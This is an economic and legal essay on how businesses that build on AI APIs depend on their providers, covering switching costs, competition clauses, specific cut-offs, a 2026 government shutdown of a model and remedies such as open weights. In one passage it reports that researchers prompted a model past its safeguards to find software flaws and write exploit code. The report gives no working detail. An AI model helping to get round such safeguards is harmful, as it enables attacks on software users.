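If OpenAI materially reduces what a service can do, it must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave and, if so, give 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found the same deadline in the terms dated January 2026. Five business days is very little time to check whether the weaker service can still do its job, such as writing acceptable letters, let alone to test a replacement.

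A fixed version of a model is available through the API only until the provider retires it. Providers usually announce the retirement date in advance, and requests to the old version fail after that date. The firm then has to test and adopt a successor, even if it was happy with the old model. A downloaded copy keeps working after the provider retires that version.

### What a firm has to redo

Connecting the letter-drafting tool to another provider might take a programmer an afternoon. Getting equally good letters out of it takes much longer.

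The firm's prompts may run to several pages. It probably added many of the instructions after a mistake, including ones such as "never promise payment", "always give the claim number" and "don't apologise twice". These instructions correct the behaviour of one model. Another model behaves differently and may follow some of them too literally, so somebody has to rewrite and test them.

The firm needs to test how the new model behaves. It can reuse its old test cases, but if its software grades each letter by comparing it with one from the previous model, the software may reject good letters that are worded differently. People then have to read many of the letters themselves. Insurers whose compliance staff approved the old system may also want to approve the new one.

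The model also uses tools, which are functions in the firm's software that it can call to do things like look up a policy or send a letter. Providers use different formats for these calls, which is easy to fix, but it is harder to check that the new model calls the right tool at the right time. This check matters because looking up the wrong customer's policy can do far more harm than clumsy writing.

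Fine-tuned versions are the hardest to move because the provider normally keeps the altered weights. The firm still has its training examples, but it must pay to train another model on them, and that model may not respond as well. The firm may have to do this even if it stays with the same provider. Google keeps customers' tuning data partly so that it can retune their models when the supported models change. By contrast, Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have fine-tuned, which they can then run elsewhere.

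All this work is a switching cost, and it gives the provider limited room to worsen its terms. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier does this after a customer has made an investment that depends on that supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm spends $10,000 a month on its API and would have to spend $60,000 on staff time to move to an equally good model that also costs $10,000 a month. If its provider raises the price by 10%, moving saves $1,000 a month and takes five years to pay off, so the firm will probably stay. If the provider doubles the price, moving pays off in six months, so the firm will probably leave.

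To replace its provider, the firm could train a small open-weight model on its archive of thousands of letters written by the provider's model. Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers ownership of the model's answers but restrict using them to train competing models. It is unclear whether a model that only writes insurance letters competes with Claude or GPT. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which its current agreement has replaced, let customers train a model to sort or classify data as long as they didn't distribute or sell it, but this exception would not have covered a model that writes letters. The firm may therefore own its letters but not be allowed to use them in the way that would most help it leave its provider.

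### Who may compete with the provider

The three largest American providers have different rules on competition.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a product that competes with the provider's | Only with Anthropic's approval | Outside the competition clause | Outside the competition clause |
| Training a rival model | Only with Anthropic's approval | Customers may not use outputs for this, with some exceptions | Customers may not use the service for this |
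| Notice of a price rise | 30 days | 14 days (May 2025 version) | 30 days |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict the use of their models to compete with them, and Anthropic's ban is the broadest. Its customers may not use Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI forbids customers to use outputs "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI’s products and services". Google forbids them to use its service "to develop models that compete with the Services". Someone who builds a rival chatbot on GPT or Gemini without training a model does not appear to break either company's competition clause, but would need Anthropic's approval to build it on Claude.

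Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) blurs this difference by stating that all three companies have an explicit policy that lets them disconnect developers of competing applications. That fits Anthropic's wording but overstates what OpenAI's and Google's clauses cover. OpenAI and Google could still hurt a competitor through prices, limits or other rules, and neither promises to stay out of its customers' markets. Google (2021) had customers acknowledge in its general API terms that it might develop competing products.

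Anthropic's clause also covers more customers as the company launches more products. When it released tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, a firm that already sold legal software built on Claude could have become a competitor without changing anything. Anthropic doesn't use the clause against everyone it could, since it continued to supply Cursor, a programming tool that competes directly with its own Claude Code. But Cursor has no guaranteed right to the service and depends on Anthropic continuing to tolerate it.

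### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the startup Windsurf made a programming tool that ran by default on a Claude model Windsurf had fine-tuned. By April 2025, Windsurf's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that the companies had agreed on a deal. In early June, before either company had announced one, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose its direct access to Claude 3 Sonnet models within five days.

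An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic also had its own programming tool to sell.

Windsurf offered models from several companies, so it could keep operating. But users complained, and some left for competing tools. A developer can depend on a particular model because customers ask for it by name, and offering other companies' models doesn't solve that problem.

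OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that included hiring Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders, and the startup Cognition bought the rest of the company in July. By November 2025, Windsurf was offering Claude again, and its default model was based on Claude. Anthropic had a sensible reason not to supply its main rival, but its decision disrupted a customer's business because of a takeover that didn't happen.

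In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. Brookings reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models at programming, writing and safety. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic's decision is easier to defend here than in Windsurf's case, because OpenAI was clearly a competitor and had strong models of its own.

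In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude. xAI had access to Claude through Cursor and, according to Brookings, was using the tool to help train and test its own model. Cursor kept its access but could no longer provide Claude to xAI. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position as a gatekeeper. That seems too harsh if xAI was using Claude to build a rival model, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Still, a company that builds on an API may find that its supplier restricts which customers it can serve.

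All three cases involved a rival laboratory or a company that a rival was reportedly buying. They suggest that Anthropic will act quickly when an important competitor stands to benefit, but they are weak evidence that it would cut off an ordinary developer whose product overlaps with its own. Nobody outside the providers knows how often they quietly slow down or restrict smaller customers.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

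The US government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 gave customers no time to prepare. Anthropic had released the model on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day, it gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday and took effect immediately. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

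The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. By prompting the model, they got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and sells Claude through its cloud.

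Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself during a dispute about its own product.

On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and other reporters rounded down.

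Fable 5 also came back with a new, stricter filter from Anthropic. The filter stopped the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had built a debugging tool on Fable 5 in the model's first three days would have had to test the tool again.

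Most customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model that same evening. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 was too new for many of them to have built much on it. An order against a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

Kahn wrote on 2 July that the shutdown had forced customers to recognise that relying on American frontier models for anything essential might be unwise, and that they at least needed a fallback. This view was especially common in Europe, but many more American businesses were also discussing open models. The best open models were Chinese, so a business that chose one risked its reputation and might face an American ban on using it. Kahn does not say how many companies switched.

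Some customers also had to ask who their own users were. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check nationality. To do so, the letter-drafting firm might have to ask every clerk at every insurer for a passport.

Switching to another American provider would not have removed the risk. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. A business in Lyon or Seoul that builds on an American API therefore depends on the US government as well as the provider, and has little hope of influencing an order like this one. Anthropic wants such orders to follow a transparent process set out in law. That would make them easier to predict and challenge, though they would still affect foreign customers.

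### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

The US government has also complained of being a dependent customer. The Pentagon refused any restrictions on its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling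 still stood in mid-November.

The majority's reasoning would apply to almost any closed provider. OpenAI and Google can influence their models too, and a hospital or a foreign ministry has the same reason as the Pentagon to worry that a supplier will change the model it relies on. But the ruling doesn't show that Anthropic would sabotage a customer, and the California decision suggests that the government may have had other motives. The Pentagon's complaint began with a disagreement about permitted uses. That is a far more ordinary problem, and customers can plan for a supplier's open refusal more easily than for the possibility that it might secretly alter its model.

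Open weights would remove most of this particular risk, since a developer can't alter a copy that the military runs itself.

### What customers get in return

Customers accept this dependence because the provider buys the chips, keeps the model running and improves it. When a better version arrives, the letter-drafting firm can try it by changing a model name in its code. A firm with its own copy of an open-weight model has to get the new version, find hardware that can run it and install it.

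A provider's repairs also reach every customer at once. Anthropic trained its new Fable 5 filter within three weeks, and every customer had it as soon as the model returned. The new filter also gave them more false alarms. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this rule hurt its relations with customers.

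Ramzanali and Rajan want a legal duty on providers to treat similar customers alike, but they accept that there are good reasons to refuse or slow down a customer, such as stopping terrorists, spammers and people trying to overload the service. Honest developers benefit when a provider bans such accounts, because abusers would otherwise use up computing power and give governments a reason to restrict the model for everyone.

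The contracts also include some protections for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend business customers against many claims that the model's answers infringe copyright. Someone who downloads open weights for free usually has to handle such a claim alone. Anthropic's contracts also bar it from training its models on what business customers send through the API, and Google makes a similar promise to paying customers. This limits one way a provider could learn from a customer and then copy the customer's product.

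Providers probably never cut off most developers who follow the rules, though no provider publishes figures that would prove it. Accepting the risk can be rational for a small firm. If the firm has a 1% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $500,000, its expected loss is $5,000 a year, much less than it would pay an engineer to run a model in-house. Brookings also notes that a provider can seriously harm a competitor by refusing to supply it only if the competitor has no other supplier, and in March 2026 developers could choose between several similarly capable programming models.

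That calculation works less well for a firm that would go bankrupt after a week without its model, since it can't average its losses over many years. It also assumes that cut-offs are random, and the known ones weren't. A developer is at much higher risk if a rival laboratory wants to buy it. A developer that works in security may lose access to some functions without breaking any rule. Developers outside the United States can all lose the same model on the same evening and have to look for replacements at the same time.

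## Whether API providers capture the value of applications

A provider can profit from a developer's work without cutting off its API access. Suppose the letter-drafting firm saves insurers a lot of time and earns a good margin. Its provider could raise the API price until little of that margin remained, or release its own letter-drafting tool, perhaps at a price the firm couldn't match while still paying for the API. People who worry about dependence often expect providers to do one of these things in every profitable market. Providers would then take the profits from products that application developers had shown customers wanted.

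Whether an API provider captures the value of an application depends on what the developer could use instead of the API and how hard the application is to copy. The best test so far is programming tools, where providers have competed with their own customers since 2025.

### Teece on who profits from an invention

In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why companies that invent something often earn little from it while imitators, customers and suppliers profit. The British company EMI, for example, brought the CT scanner to market but left the business within a decade, after General Electric and others had taken over.

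*Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, explains who profits from an invention using three factors: how well the law and the nature of the technology protect it from copying, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who owns the complementary assets. Complementary assets are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and repair services. If an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to get.

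An application built on an API seems easy to copy, because rivals can see what it does and AI can write much of the code for an imitation. The developer also needs a strong model, which only a few companies can supply. This suggests that the provider should profit greatly.

But models are also copied quickly, because open-weight models usually match a new ability within months. A provider may also lack what it needs to sell to insurers, such as their trust, connections to their claims systems, and a record of how experienced staff handle unusual cases. Teece's theory therefore favours the provider only if its model is harder to replace than the application company's customers and knowledge.

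### What a developer will pay

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an application is worth $100 a year to each user with the best closed model, and $85 with an open-weight model that costs $5 to run. Building it costs $30 per user with either model. For simplicity, assume that the developer can charge users the full value and has no other costs.

With the open model, the developer would earn $85 − $5 − $30 = $50 per user. With the closed model, it would earn $100 − $30 = $70 per user before paying for the API. It would therefore pay up to $20 per user for the closed model.

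Once the application is built on the closed model, the developer can't recover the $30 it spent building it. Moving to the open model would now cost another $10 per user for new prompts and tests, so leaving would bring in $85 − $5 − $10 = $70. Staying brings in $100 minus the API price, so the developer will now pay up to $30 for API access. If no other model were suitable, it would pay up to $100 rather than close the product, even though it would never recover the building cost.

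| Developer's situation | Best alternative | Highest API price it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Has not built the application yet | Build on the open model and earn $50 | $20 |
| Has built it on the closed model | Switch and earn $70 from then on | $30 |
| Has built it and has no other model | Close the product and earn nothing | $100 |

The rise from $20 to $30 is hold-up and equals the switching cost. The much larger rise to $100 comes from having no outside option, economists' term for the best alternative if a deal fails. The open model limits the API price even if the developer never uses it. If open models improved enough to make the application worth $95 with one of them, the highest API price before building would fall to $10.

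A developer can also anticipate hold-up. If it expects to pay $30 after building, it will earn only $40 with the closed model and will choose the open one from the start. The provider then loses the customer. A provider that wants more applications on its API therefore has good reason to keep its prices predictable, though this reason is weaker once the provider wants to sell its own version of the application.

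### The price squeeze

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out by denying them an input they need or by reducing its quality. An API provider can achieve something similar with prices alone. Suppose it charges developers $20 per user for the API and sells its own application for $45. A rival with an equally good application has to match that price. After paying for the API, it has $25 left to cover building costs of $30, so it loses $5 on every user, even though its building costs are no higher than the provider's. A rival that has already built its application may continue for a while, but developers would have no financial reason to start a new one.

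Moving to the open model wouldn't help the rival at that price. Its application would be worth $15 less to users, so it could charge only $30, which wouldn't cover its costs of $35. With the better open model, which makes the application worth $95, the rival could charge $40, earn $5 and stay in business.

The squeeze also costs the provider money. If running its model costs $5 per user, it earns 45 − 30 − 5 = $10 from its own application, but would have earned 20 − 5 = $15 by selling API access to the rival. Economists associated with the University of Chicago used similar reasoning to argue that a supplier usually has no reason to drive out its customers, since it can profit through the price it charges them for the input. If the provider raised its own price above $50 after the rivals left, new rivals could enter with the open model.

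The Chicago argument is weaker if rivals can't return quickly, perhaps because users have grown used to the provider's product. A provider may also accept lower profits because the application gives it records of people's work that help improve the model. Or it may fear that a popular application will switch its users to another model. These reasons are all plausible for programming tools.

A low price may be a squeeze, or the provider may have found a cheaper way to make a good product, and users are better off paying $45 than $100. An outsider would need to know the provider's costs to tell which explanation is right.

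### Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor built its programming tool largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic launched a competing tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A year later, Claude Code was bringing in an estimated $2.5 billion a year, compared with $2 billion for Cursor and $1 billion for OpenAI's Codex, according to Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*. In March, Brookings cited an estimate by the research firm CB Insights that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held over 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares. By June, Cursor's share had fallen from 41% to 26%, according to 雷峰网's *市场份额从41%掉到26%，Cursor凭什么还值600亿？*.

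The most recent spending figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November. Menlo combined a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers with its own estimates of the market. It is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures need some caution. It found that spending on Claude Code and Codex had grown from about $1 billion a year to $24 billion, while spending on other programming tools had grown 2.9-fold to $10 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, names Cursor, Cognition and Factory as the leaders among those other tools.

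Those growth rates imply that tools from outside the big AI laboratories fell from more than three-quarters of the market in 2025 to about 30% now, even though their sales nearly tripled. The providers captured most of the growth in programming tools but did not reduce their customers' existing revenue.

Use of the tools may be even more concentrated than spending. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of the visible work by AI agents on public GitHub to Claude Code. That share probably overstates Anthropic's lead, because the index counts different units for different tools and leaves out companies' private code.

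Rojas attributes the providers' lead to switching costs, but these should have helped Cursor, which had many engineering teams as customers before Claude Code did. Claude Code must have had an advantage that outweighed them, such as better quality or a lower price.

In *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Cursor's price rises were sending business customers to Claude Code. Some companies left both for open-source harnesses (the software that connects a model to files and tools), which cut their bills by up to 97%. This pattern would appear if Anthropic were squeezing Cursor, because Cursor has to pay API prices and Anthropic doesn't. But Cursor would also have had to raise its prices eventually if it had been selling below cost to win customers. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing what Cursor pays Anthropic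 and what Claude costs to run.

### Cursor's own models

Cursor responded by relying less on its suppliers. It trained its own model from a Chinese open-weight model, and the infrastructure company Fireworks ran the model during training, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). 钛媒体's *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* reports that Cursor's own models helped its poor gross margin recover. In terms of the worked example, Cursor improved its outside option, which should help it even if it keeps buying Claude.

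Few developers can do this yet. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers did this kind of further training in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and that 91% of them relied on outside partners. A company the size of the letter-drafting firm could probably train a small model, but it would have trouble keeping up with a lab that releases a better model every few months.

Even Cursor lost its independence. In June, SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, agreed to buy it for $60 billion to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI (WPLG, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, 2026). The sale closed in August (Moon, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, 2026). Cursor said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and could build "stronger models that are also more economical to run" (Sunil, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*, 2026).

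Cursor kept its value even though it couldn't stay independent. 钛媒体 concludes that it did almost everything right and still couldn't escape the model makers, but SpaceX paid about 30 times Cursor's estimated annual revenue at the start of the year. A buyer wouldn't pay that much for a company whose suppliers were about to take all its profit. A product manager told 雷峰网 that what matters is which tool gets into programmers' muscle memory first, and that Cursor had done this three years earlier. In Teece's terms, SpaceX had a model but lacked the complementary asset, a large group of programmers who use the same tool every day.

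Cursor's users may be worse off than its shareholders. The tool attracted users partly because it offered models from many companies. In May, before the sale, Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026) that Cursor and xAI would have a reason to favour each other under one owner. Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, now features Grok at the top of its models menu. Cursor also belongs to a direct rival of Anthropic, and Windsurf lost its access to Claude when such a rival was about to buy it.

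### Why providers move into applications

Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued in January 2026 that the cost of data centres pushes API providers to sell applications. If several companies sell equally good models, competition will drive API prices down towards the cost of running the models, leaving little to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. In Brookings' summary of the argument, model developers then "need application-layer revenue to justify the capital expenditure". The investor Paul Kedrosky similarly calls applications "the margin layer".

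Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would need to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn 10% on a projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's October filing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate.

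There is less evidence for Kshirsagar's premise that models are becoming interchangeable. Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July even though its tokens cost more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, so the company isn't yet selling at cost. Intuit's chief executive told investors in March that language models "are commodities", but Intuit sells applications and would benefit if this were true.

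Providers have other reasons to build applications. Sacra notes that Claude Code gave Anthropic constant feedback from a large group of programmers, and that the company reused the same kind of agent in Excel, PowerPoint and its Cowork product. If cost pressure is the main motive, providers might lose interest in applications when spending on data centres slows. If they mostly want feedback and a direct relationship with users, they will keep entering new markets however well the API sells.

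Foundation Capital's *When model providers eat everything* argues that model companies know which fields use their APIs heavily and which new applications are growing, and can build the promising ones into their own products. Foundation invests in application startups, so it has an interest in presenting their defences as strong, but its point about what model companies can see is sound. Even when a contract bars a provider from training on customers' text, the provider can still notice, for example, when legal software companies double their spending on its API.

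After Anthropic released its legal and financial tools in February 2026, shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell specialist information and software to legal and financial professionals, fell sharply. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted, because most law firms would still want an outside company to check such important work.

The later figures mostly agree. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), Menlo found little evidence that businesses were replacing their core systems for customer, staff and financial records. Menlo estimated that AI had cut the growth of subscription software from about 13% to 11% a year, or roughly $12 billion of sales in a market of more than $600 billion. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the collapse that share prices briefly implied. These figures cover all business software, so a small company that sells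 contract summaries might still have lost most of its customers.

### Rivalry among providers

The worked example had one closed provider. If a second offers an equally good model for $10, the developer will pay the first at most $10 before building, instead of $20. After building, it will pay up to $20 if switching costs the same $10. Competition between equally good closed models therefore protects developers even when open models are much worse.

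Many businesses already use more than one provider. SaaStr reports that in a March 2026 survey of about 500 enterprises by Enterprise Technology Research, 56% were using OpenAI's models and planned to continue, while 48% said the same of Claude and 40% of Gemini. These figures add up to 144%, so many companies must be counted more than once. Claude's share was 21% a year earlier, a rise that would be hard to explain if customers were firmly locked in.

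Spending has nevertheless become more concentrated. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, which raised their combined share from 67% to 86%. Google's share fell from 21% to 9%. A customer with contracts with three providers can still depend on one model for its most important work.

Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that frequent changes in which provider leads may not protect developers either. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader earns monopoly profits for the months after a major release, until a competitor overtakes it. This seems possible for a product whose users demand the best model. It is less of a danger to the letter-drafting firm, which can ignore most new releases.

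### Falling prices and rising bills

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if the letter-drafting firm spends $10,000 a month now, it might get the same quality for about $770 a month next year. A provider can't use a customer's dependence to charge high prices for long if the price of the ability it sells falls by over 90% in a year and the customer switches to the cheaper model.

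Businesses already pay much less for open-weight models than for closed ones, an average of $0.13 per million tokens compared with about $0.70, according to Menlo figures cited in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Open models are now an important alternative for users but account for very little of the market's revenue. Their share of American businesses' token use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

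Bills have risen despite falling prices because companies use far more tokens and often choose newer, more expensive models. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant says one client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. SaaStr reports that the average business in Menlo's survey spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it planned, but the median business spent only 1.2 times as much, so a few very heavy users raise the average.

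Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and escalating. Five months later, Menlo's figures showed no sign of such switching at Anthropic, whose share had grown.

Epoch's estimate is for a fixed level of ability, but many customers pay for the best model available. Programmers notice when a better model fixes a bug the old one couldn't, and a small improvement can save an expensive engineer hours of work, whereas an insurer gains little from slightly better-written letters. Providers should therefore find it easier to capture value in programming and other difficult work than in routine jobs that last year's models do well enough.

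### Applications the providers have not taken

Providers have made much less progress in some markets. Menlo estimates that established software companies hold 91% of AI application spending in IT departments, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources. SaaStr names ServiceNow as the leader in IT and Workday in human resources. These companies' systems already hold customers' records, approvals and access rules. An AI agent that books an employee's parental leave has to work inside one of those systems, whichever model it uses. Teece's theory predicts this when the customer relationship is harder to replace than the model.

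Young companies have done well too. SaaStr reports that Sierra and Decagon lead a $2.7 billion market for AI customer service, and that the investment firm Sapphire Ventures counted more than 80 AI startups with annual revenue above $100 million.

Application companies pay some of their revenue to model providers, however, so revenue alone doesn't show whether they make a profit. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* calculates that Harvey, which makes legal software, raised nearly four times as much from investors as it earned over the same 12 months. It goes too far in suggesting that investors therefore fund all of Harvey's payments to Anthropic and OpenAI, since Harvey's sales might cover them. But the case does show that fast growth and large funding rounds can hide the fact that a business doesn't yet support itself. Established companies' profits are also poor evidence,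 because most come from products they sold long before they added AI. Application companies can plausibly keep a healthy profit while relying on APIs, but public figures don't yet establish that they can.

Foundation Capital advises startups to do work that a provider would find tedious to learn. One of its companies, Fulcrum, processes insurance claims, whose rules differ by policy and place. Its software refers uncertain cases to a human adjuster and learns from the adjuster's decisions. After a few years, Fulcrum should have a record of unusual cases that a provider couldn't get by improving its model. The letter-drafting firm could build a similar record from the corrections clerks make to its drafts, but a firm whose product is mainly a good prompt has no such record to protect it.

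### How the money divides

Estimates of AI revenue differ widely because they count different things. For 2025, *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* found figures ranging from $37 billion, Menlo Ventures' estimate of business spending on generative AI, to nearly $1.5 trillion, Gartner's forecast of all AI spending. Ramzanali and Wheeler mistakenly describe the $37 billion as payments for access to models. It covers all business spending on generative AI, including $19 billion on applications (Menlo Ventures 2025).

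The table gives the most useful figures for 2026. They overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Part of the industry | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | About $690 billion | Planned 2026 investment by the largest cloud companies, some of it for purposes other than AI |
| Model development | $102.5 billion | Annualized spending on developing models |
| Leading model providers | $122.7 billion | Annualized business spending on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including their own applications |
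| Applications | $77.3 billion | Annualized business spending on all AI applications, including the providers' |

The providers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, which supports the view that they are capturing more of the value. They also appear to own about half of the application market. Claude Code and Codex account for $24 billion, and the providers' chatbots account for roughly another $15 billion, judging by the difference between Menlo's chatbot figures with and without them.

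But the providers pass much of this money on. Menlo calculates that every dollar spent on developing models this year produces $1.70 of revenue, including sales by application companies and others. The figure for the three leading providers alone is about $1.20, from which they still have to pay to run the models.

The largest sums go to hardware. The cloud companies' planned investment is almost four times what businesses spend on using AI, so Nvidia and other suppliers are being paid now, while the cloud companies and model providers have to wait for customers. The comparison doesn't prove that the cloud companies are overspending, because some of what they buy will serve consumers or last for many years.

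### Why chip and cloud companies like cheap models

A model needs a computer to run, so companies that sell computing power gain when models become cheaper. Economists call products that are used together, such as printers and ink, complements.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a business has three tasks for AI, worth 10, 6 and 3 cents each. A computing company charges 2 cents per task. If the model's owner charges another 5 cents per task, only the 10-cent task is worth doing, and the computing company earns 2 cents. If the model is free, the business runs all three tasks and the computing company earns 6 cents.

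The growth of open models fits this pattern. Their average price fell by more than two-thirds in the year to September, while 观察者网 reports that American businesses used 22.5 times as many tokens from them. Spending on them therefore rose about sevenfold. Lower prices can't explain all of this growth, since the models also improved and businesses used 12 times as many tokens from closed models. But the companies renting out the hardware gained whatever the cause.

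This gives Nvidia and the cloud companies a commercial reason to support open weights, as many of them did in the July letter. But Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in OpenAI, and that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested billions in Anthropic. If free models ruined Anthropic's business, its suppliers would lose an investment and a major customer.

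Nvidia would probably do best if many laboratories competed to train expensive models and customers could use most of the results cheaply. A single dominant provider would be a greater threat to it, because that provider could bargain hard over chip prices. Application developers therefore have an ally in Nvidia against high model prices, but not against high computing prices. Hardware may become the largest expense for a developer that switches from a closed provider to an open-weight model.

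## What would reduce developers' dependence

A developer can protect itself from its provider by keeping an open-weight model to fall back on, or by buying from several providers. Governments could also pass laws against unfair treatment of API customers. The table compares how these remedies would affect the letter-drafting firm.

| What happens | Open-weight copy | Several providers | Fair-access law |
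|---|---|---|---|
| The provider cuts off the firm | The copy keeps working | The firm moves to another model | The provider needs a good reason |
| The provider raises its price for everyone | The copy costs no more to run | Helps if other providers charge less | No help |
| The provider retires the model | The copy keeps working | The firm has to adapt to another model | No help |
| The provider sells its own letter-drafting tool | The firm can compete without the provider's model | Helps unless every provider excludes competitors | The provider can't favour its own tool |
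| A government orders the model off | The copy keeps working | Helps if the order leaves other models available | No help |

The open-weight copy does best in every row, but only if the firm can afford to run it and it writes good enough letters.

### A copy as a way out

An adequate open model limits what the provider can charge even if the firm never runs it, as in the earlier pricing example. But running a large model is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, leaving no room for the model to work. Renting 24 of these chips for a month at, say, $3 an hour each would cost the firm about $52,000, more than five times its $10,000 API bill. Some large models need less equipment. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes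 a model with 816 billion weights that runs on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers. A much smaller model may also be good enough for insurance letters.

Most small firms would probably pay a hosting company to run an open model on machines shared with other customers. The host could raise its price or close the firm's account, but the firm could then take the same model to another host and keep its prompts and tests. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from dozens of laboratories, grew from 78 hosts to 131 in a year, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026).

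Open models lag behind closed ones by several months, so they are a weaker alternative for difficult work such as programming. The web-hosting company Vercel runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter's. In July, Anthropic received more than 80% of customers' spending on coding agents there, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation.

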